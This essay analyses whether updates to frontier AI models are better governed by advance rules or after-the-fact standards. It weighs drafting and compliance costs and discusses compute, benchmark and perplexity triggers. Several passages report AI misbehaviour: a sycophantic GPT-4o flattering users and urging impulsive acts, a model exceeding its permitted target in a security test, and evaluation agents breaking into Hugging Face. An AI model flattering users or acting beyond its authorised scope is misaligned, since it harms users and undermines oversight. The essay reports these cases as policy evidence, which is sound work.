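# Ex ante rules or ex post standards for governing frontier model updates

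## What is an update, and what separates a rule from a standard?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models and keep changing them after release. The changes range from a new version with a new name to a single sentence added to the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. An update, in the sense that matters for law, is any change the developer makes to what a model can or will do.

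Lawmakers who want updates to be safe can go about it in two ways. They can write down beforehand which changes need which tests, and what follows if a test goes badly. Or they can impose a broad duty, such as taking reasonable care, and leave a regulator or a court to work out what that duty demanded of a particular change. Legal scholars call the detailed advance command a rule and the broad duty a standard. (Technical standards, the documents that engineering bodies publish, are something else.)

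### The kinds of update

The most visible kind of update is a new model version. OpenAI released two in November 2026 and promised, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, better results on demanding tasks with less generated text.

Further training of a model that keeps its name is harder to notice. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new training made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), one cause was that OpenAI gave too much weight to users' "thumbs up" clicks during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Commenting on OpenAI's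 account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch.

New versions and further training usually alter a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but many other updates leave them unchanged. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, went through three such updates in the spring of 2026, and users complained for six weeks. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how much computing the model spends on thinking before it answers, because long thinking made the program look frozen. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users found the product less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it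 shipped an efficiency improvement that contained a bug. On April 16 it changed the system prompt, the standing text that precedes each user's words, to tell the model to be less wordy. Coding quality fell, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

The weights stayed the same throughout, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The episode is useful for thinking about law because the developer found it hard to see what it had done. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, and Anthropic admits that at first neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

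Developers can also change what a model can do by changing its tools. A model works inside a harness (also called a scaffold), software that repeatedly calls the model, passes it tools and keeps its notes. In September 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra along with a new version of the harness in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the two together finished computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as before on one benchmark, but does not separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

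A developer can also change what users can get out of a model, without changing the model itself, by loosening its safeguards, the filters and monitors around it. The same announcement reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested with its production safeguards off, went beyond the target it had permission to touch 48% of the time when given difficult or impossible tasks in a security-focused test. OpenAI gives no matching figure with the safeguards on, so the size of their effect is unknown.

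### More capability without more training

Lawmakers have tended to define updates by the training involved. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes one such definition in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Under the bill, a covered model would have become a new covered model if someone fine-tuned it (trained it further) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, at a cost above $10 million. This definition is easy to check, but it covers none of the changes in the Claude Code episode.

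The clearest numbers on how much such changes can matter come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol played them badly. The benchmark's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a summary instead of cutting the record. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with no new training.

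ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found a similar gap with the next model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Reasoning effort mattered only in the standard harness, where the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum (though it was 35.2% with effort set to "none"). In the other harness, scores were between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. So nobody can say what a change in computing per answer will do without knowing what software surrounds the model.

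These comparisons are of test set-ups on puzzle games. OpenAI already used both settings in its products, so customers did not suddenly get a model three times as good, and game scores don't measure danger. But the effect also appears on other benchmarks. *Mingbird* (2026), a paper about harnesses for small models, reviews the year's studies. In one, by Starace, the same model's score on a test for general assistants varied by up to 28 points depending on the harness. In another, the ranking of frontier models reversed when the harness changed.

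There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes an attempt to put a harness's gains back into the weights by training a "student" model on records of a harnessed model's work. The student did significantly worse. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, the paper proves that a harness which repeatedly calls even a trivial model can compute things that a single pass through a network of fixed depth cannot. A larger student or a longer written chain of reasoning can narrow the gap, but some of a deployed system's abilities are still not in its weights, and an inspector who examined only the weights would miss them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, accordingly recommends that developers test the complete configuration they mean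 to deploy, including its retained memory, tool policies and workflows.

A law on updates therefore has to name all these levers, or else use words broad enough to take them in.

### When the law gets its content

The usual definition of rules and standards comes from the Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes them by whether the law gets its content before people act (a rule) or after (a standard). In Kaplow's example, a rule forbids driving faster than 55 miles per hour on expressways, while a standard forbids driving at an "excessive speed". A court applying the rule only has to determine how fast the car was going. If it applies the standard, it must also decide what speed was excessive on that road in that weather. Kaplow uses the distinction to compare what each form costs to write, obey and apply.

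The fine-tuning clause in SB 1047 is a rule in this sense. An example of a standard appears in one developer's safety framework, the published document in which a company describes how it assesses and limits severe risks. The company promises to re-test deployed models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities." Nobody knows what "major" and "meaningfully" require until someone applies them to an actual change. A framework is a company's promise and not a statute, but the drafting problem is the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 0% for its commitments on the frequency of testing. The study instead proposes a fixed interval combined with a trigger tied to growth in "effective compute", meaning training computation adjusted for better methods. A new harness would not set off the compute trigger, but it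 would be covered at the next scheduled test.

### Four separate choices

Much of the argument about AI law runs several questions together. When the content is fixed is only one of them.

Another is when someone reviews the conduct. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, lists three possible times. The state can step in before the act, as when a restaurant must pass a safety inspection before it opens. It can step in after the act whether or not any harm resulted, as when a driver gets a ticket for running a stop sign or a hotel that never had a fire is fined for lacking sprinklers. Or it can step in only after harm occurs, as it does under accident law.

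The level of detail is easily confused with Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards, but he treats it separately, since a rule can be crude and a standard can be intricate. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, contained both a simple rule and a detailed standard. Its main definition of the models it covered ran to several conditions and three worked examples of danger, and it included models whose developers had fitted safeguards. It was still a standard, because it depended on "high levels of performance" at tasks posing "a serious risk", and somebody would have had to decide later what those words meant. The stopgap definition for general-purpose models was a rule consisting of one number, 10²⁶ operations of training. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts requirements by how specific they are, on a spectrum from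 "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to an obligation to follow a named test protocol. This often gives the same result as Kaplow's distinction, but not always.

Finally, the command may be written by a legislature, an agency, an outside body or the developer itself. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an agency can revise a definition faster and with more expertise, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and better withstands challenge in court. Under the final text of SB 1047, an agency could reset the computing thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could alter the dollar amounts. Finance scholars have also found the source of law hard to separate from its timing, and *The Timing and Source of Regulation* proposes to analyse the two as distinct variables.

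If the level of detail and the author are set aside, the two choices about time give four arrangements:

| | Review before release | Review after release |
|---|---|---|
| **Content fixed in advance (rule)** | The law names a test and a pass mark. An inspector checks the result, and the update stays unreleased until it passes. | The law names the same test. The developer releases on its own authority, and a regulator later audits the records and fines it for any test it skipped. |
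| **Content decided on application (standard)** | The developer applies for a permit, and an agency decides whether this update is safe enough. | Someone whom the update has harmed sues for negligence, and a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care. |

People tend to picture only the top-left and bottom-right cells, but the other two are also ordinary. Police enforce a rule after the fact when they issue a speeding ticket, and a fine for a skipped test works the same way. A discretionary permit applies a standard before release. It still fits Kaplow's definition of a standard, because the agency decides what "safe enough" means only after the developer has built the update and asked to ship it. The right-hand column combines two of Shavell's times, since a regulator can impose the fine before any harm occurs, while the lawsuit can only follow harm.

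The terms "ex ante" and "ex post" add to the confusion, because people who agree on every feature of a law can still disagree about which term applies. Kaplow uses "ex ante" for law whose content exists before people act. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur* uses it for any scheme that penalises people for raising a risk, even before harm occurs, and "ex post" for one that waits for the harm. Under that second usage, the fine for a skipped test is ex ante regulation, although it comes after release.

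### The short case for each side

The case for rules, as Schuett and colleagues argue, is that specific ones offer certainty and are easy to enforce. An engineer can look up whether a change needs testing, and a regulator can prove a breach from records. A vague duty leaves the first judgement to the company that wants to release the update, and companies misjudge even in good faith, as when Anthropic's own tests made the lower effort setting look nearly harmless. Those who favour rules often also want review before harm occurs. Galle (2015) argues in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* that regulating after the event can carry a prohibitive social cost, above all where limited-liability firms cause the damage, since their owners can lose no more than they invested.

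A standard can cover changes that nobody thought to list. A trigger based on the number of training operations would have missed the two settings that nearly tripled a model's score. It would also have missed the Claude Code bug, and so might a longer list of planned changes, because nobody at Anthropic meant to alter the model's behaviour. A duty of reasonable care covers all of these without amendment. Specific rules also go out of date and encourage box-ticking, as Schuett and colleagues also say. A broad principle suits a regulator that is not yet sure what conduct would serve its aim. On timing, the legal scholar Kyle Logue argues that liability after the event makes better use of what firms know about preventing harm. But in his reply to Galle, *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016), he argues that the best answer to many market failures combines ex ante and ex post instruments.

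Much of the disagreement is about the facts of the industry. Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles under close oversight. They say this preference assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can prescribe them. They acknowledge that anyone who doubts these assumptions may have reason to want more rules.

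## When is a detailed rule worth its cost?

Working out what safety requires of an update costs money, whether a legislature does it beforehand or a court does it afterwards. Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards at three stages: making the law, deciding how to act under it, and applying it to what people did.

Writing a detailed rule is expensive. For model updates, an agency would have to find out which tests detect dangerous abilities, set passing scores, consult developers and get the rule approved. Taxpayers bear most of this cost, though companies pay for their own lobbying. A standard such as a duty to take reasonable care can be written in one sentence, at little cost to the public.

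Developers pay the cost of deciding how to act. Under a rule, they mainly pay to run the listed tests. Under a standard, they pay lawyers and technical experts to predict what a regulator or court would call reasonable, and the prediction may still be wrong. If somebody then challenges the update, the government and the parties share the cost of applying the law. That cost is higher under a standard because they have to argue about what a careful developer would have done, probably with experts on both sides.

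A rule therefore moves spending from companies and courts to the lawmaker, and a lawmaker who considers only its own budget will write too few rules. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, described an example in 1983. The Securities and Exchange Commission used to send people individual letters telling them whether they could resell unregistered securities, but later replaced the letters with five objective criteria. The letters had been simple to produce, so the agency may have saved little, but the sellers probably saved more in legal fees.

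Legislatures have another reason to write vague laws. Diver (1983) points out in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* that agreement is harder to reach when more people have to agree and their values are further apart. Members who disagree about how much risk is too much can all vote for a ban on "unreasonable" risk.

### How often the question comes up

Kaplow's main argument for rules is that they cost less than standards when the same question comes up often. For example, a rule can list the chemicals that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard can forbid the release of "hazardous" substances and let the courts decide which ones qualify. Either way, someone has to study whether a given chemical is dangerous. Under the rule, the government pays for one study. Under the standard, every factory that uses the chemical has to assess it, and so does a court whenever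 a case arises. One study is far cheaper if thousands of plants discharge the same solvent, but if a single plant might use some rare compound once, the government does better to wait and see whether anyone releases it.

Rules also change behaviour more reliably, because people are more likely to follow law they can learn cheaply. According to Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), when it is expensive to find out how the law treats an act, people with little to gain from the act give it up, even if it is harmless. People with a lot to gain go ahead without checking, and only those in between pay to find out. If developers behave the same way, they will give a hard-to-interpret duty the least attention before their most profitable releases, which may well be the ones that add the most capability.

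For the same reason, total compliance spending is a poor guide to whether a law is too detailed. Spending may be low only because nobody reads the law. It may be high because the details matter to many firms' decisions, in which case simplifying the law would lose the benefit along with the expense.

### What precedent does to a standard

A standard gets more definite with use. Suppose a court holds that a developer should have re-tested its model after rewriting the system prompt. The next developer can look up that judgment, so for system prompt changes the standard now works much like a rule. Kaplow adds that this can happen without a judgment. If everyone knows courts will rely on a particular government study of dangerous chemicals, the effect is almost the same as if a rule had adopted the study's results.

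This saves effort because courts fill in only the parts of the law that somebody needs, but everyone who acts before the first judgment has to guess, and the first litigants pay for guidance that their competitors then use for free. Precedent also requires decision-makers to publish their reasons. Diver describes how the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who charters national banks in the US, decided applications under an 1864 law with little or no explanation. More than a century later, applicants had virtually no case law to consult. Private settlements over AI updates would leave just as little precedent.

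### Over- and under-inclusive rules

A rule that costs little to administer is no use if it produces the wrong result. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to stop, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that it should cover. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, had already treated the amount of detail in law as something to optimise, weighing these errors against the costs of writing and enforcing rules. Diver builds loosely on their categories. He says greater precision affects how many people comply, how over- or under-inclusive the rule is, and how much it costs to make and apply.

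Diver's main example is a US rule that had grounded commercial pilots at 60 since 1959. He compares it with two alternatives, a ban on any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" and tables combining age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. The age limit is easy to understand, but it grounds healthy pilots and may leave some unfit younger ones flying. The ban on unreasonable risk seems closest to the rule's purpose, but people will interpret it differently. The tables might sort pilots accurately and objectively, but would be hard to use. Diver doubts that any fourth version escapes the trade-off. Adding a list of factors to the vague version ("taking into consideration the person's age, physical condition ...") helps little if nobody knows how much weight to give each one.

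All three versions have counterparts for updates. A training-compute trigger like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 resembles the age limit. It would miss changes to the harness and would cover a large training run that only improved a model's Portuguese. A standard covering "major updates that could meaningfully enhance" capabilities resembles the ban on unreasonable risk. A table of training compute, tools, reasoning effort and safeguards might do better than either, but no one knows how to fill it in.

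Standards also produce errors, because the people who apply them misread them. So the fair comparison is between the drafter's mistakes and those of everyone who later interprets a vague phrase. The severity of the mistakes matters too. The Administrative Conference thought the aviation regulator had accepted the loss of some fit pilots, and the cost of training their replacements, because it feared accidents more.

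### The break-even point

Ignoring errors for the moment, a rule is cheaper than a standard when

extra drafting cost < number of updates × saving per update.

The saving per update has two parts: the difference in the developer's compliance cost, and the difference in adjudication cost multiplied by the share of updates that a court or regulator judges. The figures below are invented and assume that this share is one in ten.

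| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, once | $20m | $2m |
| Compliance, per update | $0.2m | $0.5m |
| Adjudication, per case | $0.5m | $2m |
| Average adjudication cost per update (one in ten) | $0.05m | $0.2m |
| Total per update | $0.25m | $0.7m |

The rule costs $18m more to draft than the standard but saves $0.45m on each update. After 40 updates, the two options have each cost $30m in total, and the rule is cheaper from then on.

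The 40 updates needed to break even include those by every developer the law covers, for as long as the rule stays in use. If new technology forces a redraft, there is a new drafting cost to recover. Society as a whole breaks even at 40 updates, but the agency may break even much later. If the agency pays for drafting and every adjudication, while developers pay for compliance, the agency saves only $0.15m per update and doesn't break even until the 120th.

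Precedent can keep the total cost of a standard below that of a rule if courts settle the law early enough. Forty updates produce about four adjudicated cases. If those four judgments make the law clear enough that later updates cost no more than they would under a rule, the standard remains the less expensive choice. If the courts need ten judgments, about a hundred updates go by first, and the standard ends up costing $27m more than a rule would have.

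Differences in error rates can overturn this calculation. If a wrong decision costs $5m, and the rule gets 6% of updates wrong against 2% for the standard, the rule's extra mistakes cost $0.2m per update and break-even moves from 40 updates to 72. If the rule gets 11% wrong, its saving disappears and it never recovers its drafting cost. When risks are severe, the drafting cost hardly matters. If letting a dangerous update through costs $1bn, one extra miss per thousand updates costs $1m per update, more than twice what the rule saves. But if the standard has that extra miss, because developers guess in their own favour, the rule is ahead by the thirteenth update. The result depends most on the relative error rates, which nobody has measured.

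### What the real numbers look like

Release frequency is the easiest figure to estimate. GPT-4o had five major updates in roughly its first year. Five developers, each with one model changing at that pace, would make 25 updates a year, and the invented rule would reach its break-even point of 40 updates after about nineteen months. Claude Code had three changes in six weeks, or 26 a year if that pace held. Five such products would reach 40 updates in under four months. Both counts are probably too low, since developers have several products each and the Claude Code changes are public knowledge because they went wrong.

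However, a broad definition of "update" adds many cases but lowers the average saving, because most of the added cases are small changes. No company would spend half a million dollars on legal and technical advice about one sentence in a system prompt. If a rule saves $10,000 on a change like that, it must apply to 1,800 such changes to recover $18m. Five products updated at the Claude Code rate would take nearly fourteen years to make that many.

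There seem to be no public figures for the cost of taking one frontier update through a legal requirement, and no consistent record of how long safety testing takes per update. Kaplow's analysis assumes such costs are public, but here mostly only the developers know them. The $0.2m and $0.5m in the example could each be wrong by a factor of ten.

Older government programmes give at least a sense of scale. The US disability insurance scheme received over 1.2 million claims a year around 1980. According to Diver, processing a claim cost $171 on average in 1978, while another estimate put a contested hearing at $500 to $1,000. In 1978 the agency adopted a detailed grid for deciding claims, and both Diver and the Administrative Conference thought the volume justified it. Bank chartering drew only about 120 formal applications a year in the 1970s, and Diver defended its vague criteria.

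Major frontier updates look more like bank charter applications than disability claims in number, which favours a standard, but the saving per case also matters. The Comptroller decided charter applications informally, usually after a field examination and a few internal reviews, so clearer criteria would have saved little per case. A negligence suit over a frontier model would cost far more. If a small expert agency instead judged updates quickly and without hearings, most of the saving from a rule would disappear. Diver's account therefore suggests that the case for rules depends heavily on who would apply the standard.

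Detail does not always make a law cheaper to apply, either. In 1977 the US Labor Department wrote very detailed rules on how employers had to look for American workers before hiring from abroad. The Administrative Conference found that the rules raised many new questions of interpretation and that officials spent longer on each case, though this was partly because the Department had also changed the test. Parole guidelines did not cut costs either. Applying cost prisoners almost nothing, so nearly all of them kept applying, including those with no chance. In the invented example, if compliance costs the same under a rule and a standard, the rule saves only on adjudication and breaks even at 120 updates instead of 40.

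### Are updates too unlike one another?

The frequency argument works only for updates that raise the same question. Kaplow makes this point about negligence law, where accidents are common but many kinds of accident are rare. A code that settled all of them in advance would mostly cover accidents that never happen. Updates may vary in the same way. The GPT-4o and Claude Code changes had little in common, and a rule written with one of them in mind might have done nothing about the others. If forty updates raise forty different questions, each question needs its own rule, and no rule would be used nearly often enough to justify drafting it.

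The costs and savings can be calculated separately for each kind of update. If a rule covering only new model versions costs $6m more to draft than leaving them to the standard, and saves $0.45m per version, it pays for itself at the fourteenth version. Rules for rare kinds of update would never save enough to cover their extra drafting costs.

The disability grid suggests that an agency can write a detailed rule for varied cases if a few facts predict the outcome. No two claimants have the same medical history and working life, so the cases were at least as varied as model updates. But physical capacity, age, education and work experience largely determined whether someone could work, so the agency could build the grid on them. Some of the resulting decisions were wrong, but Diver reports that the errors clustered near the line between disabled and not disabled, where a wrong answer does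 less damage. Cases also varied in bank chartering, and there rule-writing failed because nobody could find a few facts that predicted the outcome. The Comptroller's economists tried to build models that would predict a new bank's economic effects, but the early results were discouraging.

Nobody has yet found features of an AI update that reliably predict whether it is safe. The ARC-AGI-3 scores showed that neither the amount of training nor the reasoning effort is a reliable guide. This is a strong argument against any rule that tries to sort updates into safe and unsafe from a description of the change.

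The differences between updates are a much weaker objection to a rule about which tests to run. A developer can run the same tests on a retrained model, a new harness or an edited prompt, because the tests examine what the finished system does. One rule can then cover forty dissimilar updates, which spreads the work of drafting it over all of them. The difficulty returns with behaviour that the tests don't cover. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would probably have passed a fixed set of tests for hacking and weapons knowledge.

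## What does rapid technical change do to rules?

A rule that needs 40 updates to repay its drafting cost has to stay useful for 40 updates, and AI may change too much before then. Lawyers call this the pacing problem: technology moves faster than the law that governs it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, writing in 2011, traced it to two causes. Many laws assume that technology will stand still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have all become slower to adjust. (AI companies now use "pacing" in almost the opposite sense, for slowing the technology so that safety work can catch up.)

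*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) identifies four problems that new technology can cause for law: people may do new things that no law addresses, it may be unclear how an old law applies to those things, an old law may cover too much or too little once practices change, or the reason for the law may disappear. Rules for model updates can have all four problems. For example, a rule about "fine-tuning" leaves it unclear whether a new harness counts, and a required test that every model passes no longer serves a purpose.

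Fast-moving fields are usually thought to need standards, because a judge applying a standard can use what is known at the time of judgment, while a rule reflects only what its drafters knew. Kaplow accepts the point but treats it as a matter of cost. A legislature can amend a rule. If new facts call for a new study, someone has to do that study under a standard too, perhaps once per case. The precedents that give a standard its content can also go out of date, just as a rule can. On this view, lawmakers have to ask how many decisions a rule will govern before it needs replacing.

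### How long a rule has to last

In the invented example, a rule cost $18m more to draft than a standard and saved $0.45m on each update. Suppose that developers together make 40 updates a year. Then

net gain = 40 × years of useful life × $0.45m − $18m.

| Useful life of the rule | Updates covered | Saving | Net gain over the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 20 | $9m | −$9m |
| One year | 40 | $18m | $0 |
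| Two years | 80 | $36m | $18m |

In this calculation, faster progress hurts rules when they go stale faster than the number of updates grows. If developers ship twice as many updates and rules go stale twice as fast, each rule still covers the same number of updates, so the result doesn't change.

Replacing a short-lived rule is worse than the result in the first line of the table. The standard cost $2m to write, but nobody has to write it again, so the second six-month rule costs the full $20m and saves only $9m, a loss of $11m.

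The table also assumes that the rule is repealed the day it stops being useful, but legislatures are rarely that prompt. If the rule goes stale after six months but stays in force for two years, developers keep paying for tests that are no longer informative, and they may release a dangerous update because it passed. If this adds $0.3m to the cost of each of the remaining 60 updates, it cancels the $18m gain. If it adds $1m, the rule ends up $42m worse than the standard, whereas repeal at six months would have limited the loss to $9m. Because the drafting money is already spent, a stale rule is worth keeping only while the extra cost per update stays below the $0.45m that the rule saves.

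How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends a good deal on its trigger, the condition that makes a change large enough to require testing or review. Lawmakers and developers have mainly considered basing triggers on training compute, benchmark scores and, since November 2026, perplexity.

### Training compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and a regulator can check it. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that better methods let developers build highly capable models with less compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, far below a threshold set at 10²⁶.

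Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, passed on a clarification that the figure includes post-training. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted that Anthropic's largest models may still be above that threshold. No training threshold covers the computing used per answer, and increasing that was enough to raise GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 45 points on the standard set-up.

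In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the hack fell outside SB 53, the narrower safety law that California adopted after the veto of SB 1047. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute had left the incident unregulated, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵.

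Lowering the compute threshold creates different errors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and help the best-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the proposed threshold at about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since some frontier models evidently used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks's concern about small firms still holds, because as computing gets cheaper, more of them will train unremarkable models that exceed any fixed threshold.

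SB 1047's final text tried to deal with this by covering only models that also cost more than $100m to train. This condition made no difference in 2024, when 10²⁶ operations cost more than that anyway, but it would have exempted larger and larger training runs as prices fell. Until December, lawmakers were also choosing these numbers with incomplete information, since laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret from competitors.

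### Benchmark scores

A trigger based on test scores measures capability more directly, and it covers gains from any source, including a new harness. Its weakness is that as models approach the maximum score, the test has little room left to measure further gains. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every game in it and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

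A rule written in March that required a special review of any model scoring above 50% would have covered no models at the time. In July it would still have missed GPT-5.6 Sol, even with the two settings that nearly tripled its score, but by September it would have covered GPT-6 Astra. Soon it would cover every new frontier version and no longer pick out the unusual ones. A rule that required review after a five-point gain would eventually cover too little, because a model that had reached 100% could never trigger it again, however much its developer improved it.

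One remedy is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this. It has no fixed maximum and can add harder tests as models approach the top score on older ones. A rule could then require full testing whenever a model scores ten points above the last one tested. The best score has recently risen by 16.6 points a year, so this rule would trigger a review roughly every seven months, and more often if progress sped up. Progress did speed up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before.

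However, the index is imprecise at the scale of a single update. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is nearly seven points wide, or about five months of progress at the frontier, so two honest laboratories could disagree about whether an update had crossed the threshold. A legislature that wrote the index into law would also let whoever chooses the tests decide part of the rule.

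### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th token that actually came, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ).

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers track this loss during the first large training run. It is the logarithm of perplexity, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 8 for a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight.

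OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on November 22 that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's own figures as a first step. On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would follow a breach. Each limit would be a number, as in a rule, but the test for moving it would be a standard, since somebody would have to judge whether people can still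 monitor what the models do.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, gives GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 nearly the same loss, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than another reasoning model, o3, yet scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

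Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes from OpenAI's own chart that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress came from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining improved again with GPT-5.3. A rule written in 2023 that was triggered by perplexity would have looked useless for years before becoming relevant.

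Ivanov tried to measure this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its perplexity and release date. Among models of equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading laboratories, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does. None of these developers was working under a cap, and one that was would put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict.

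Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make a model's perplexity look worse by changing how they train it, without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think auditors would catch anything that crude. They are less sure about a developer who trains for a different objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, or changes how the model splits text into tokens. Someone would have to decide whether such a change was cheating or ordinary research, so the precise rule would need a standard to keep developers from evading it.

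Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models behaving in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. An outdated trigger is therefore worse than a merely incomplete one, because developers would shift their work to the part of training that the law doesn't cover.

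Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. Because perplexity doesn't capture later training, they would add other limits, and they expect a crude shared standard to improve with use. That is a fair defence of perplexity as one limit on the whole industry, but it does little to help govern updates. Pretraining perplexity can show that a company has built a new base model, though this is seldom in doubt. It does not change when a developer retrains the model to be friendlier, adds tools, edits the system prompt or removes a safeguard.

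### Can rules keep up?

An expiry date is the simplest way to end a stale rule without waiting for a legislature to notice it. In the example where a stale rule added $1m to the cost of each update, automatic expiry after six months would have saved $33m. But expiry is dangerous if no replacement is ready. It is also a problem for caps, because developers keep finding better training methods that they cannot fully use while a cap is in force. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit loosened. A cap that lapsed on a fixed date might therefore produce the abrupt jump in capability that it was meant to prevent.

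An agency can also revise the details while the statute stays the same. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission may change the number as algorithms and hardware improve. In the invented example, a revision every six months pays for itself if it costs less than $9m, the amount the rule saves in that time. At $4m per revision, the rule would be $6m ahead of the standard after two years, despite losing $9m in the first six months. If each revision required new research and a full consultation at $12m, the rule would fall further behind the standard.

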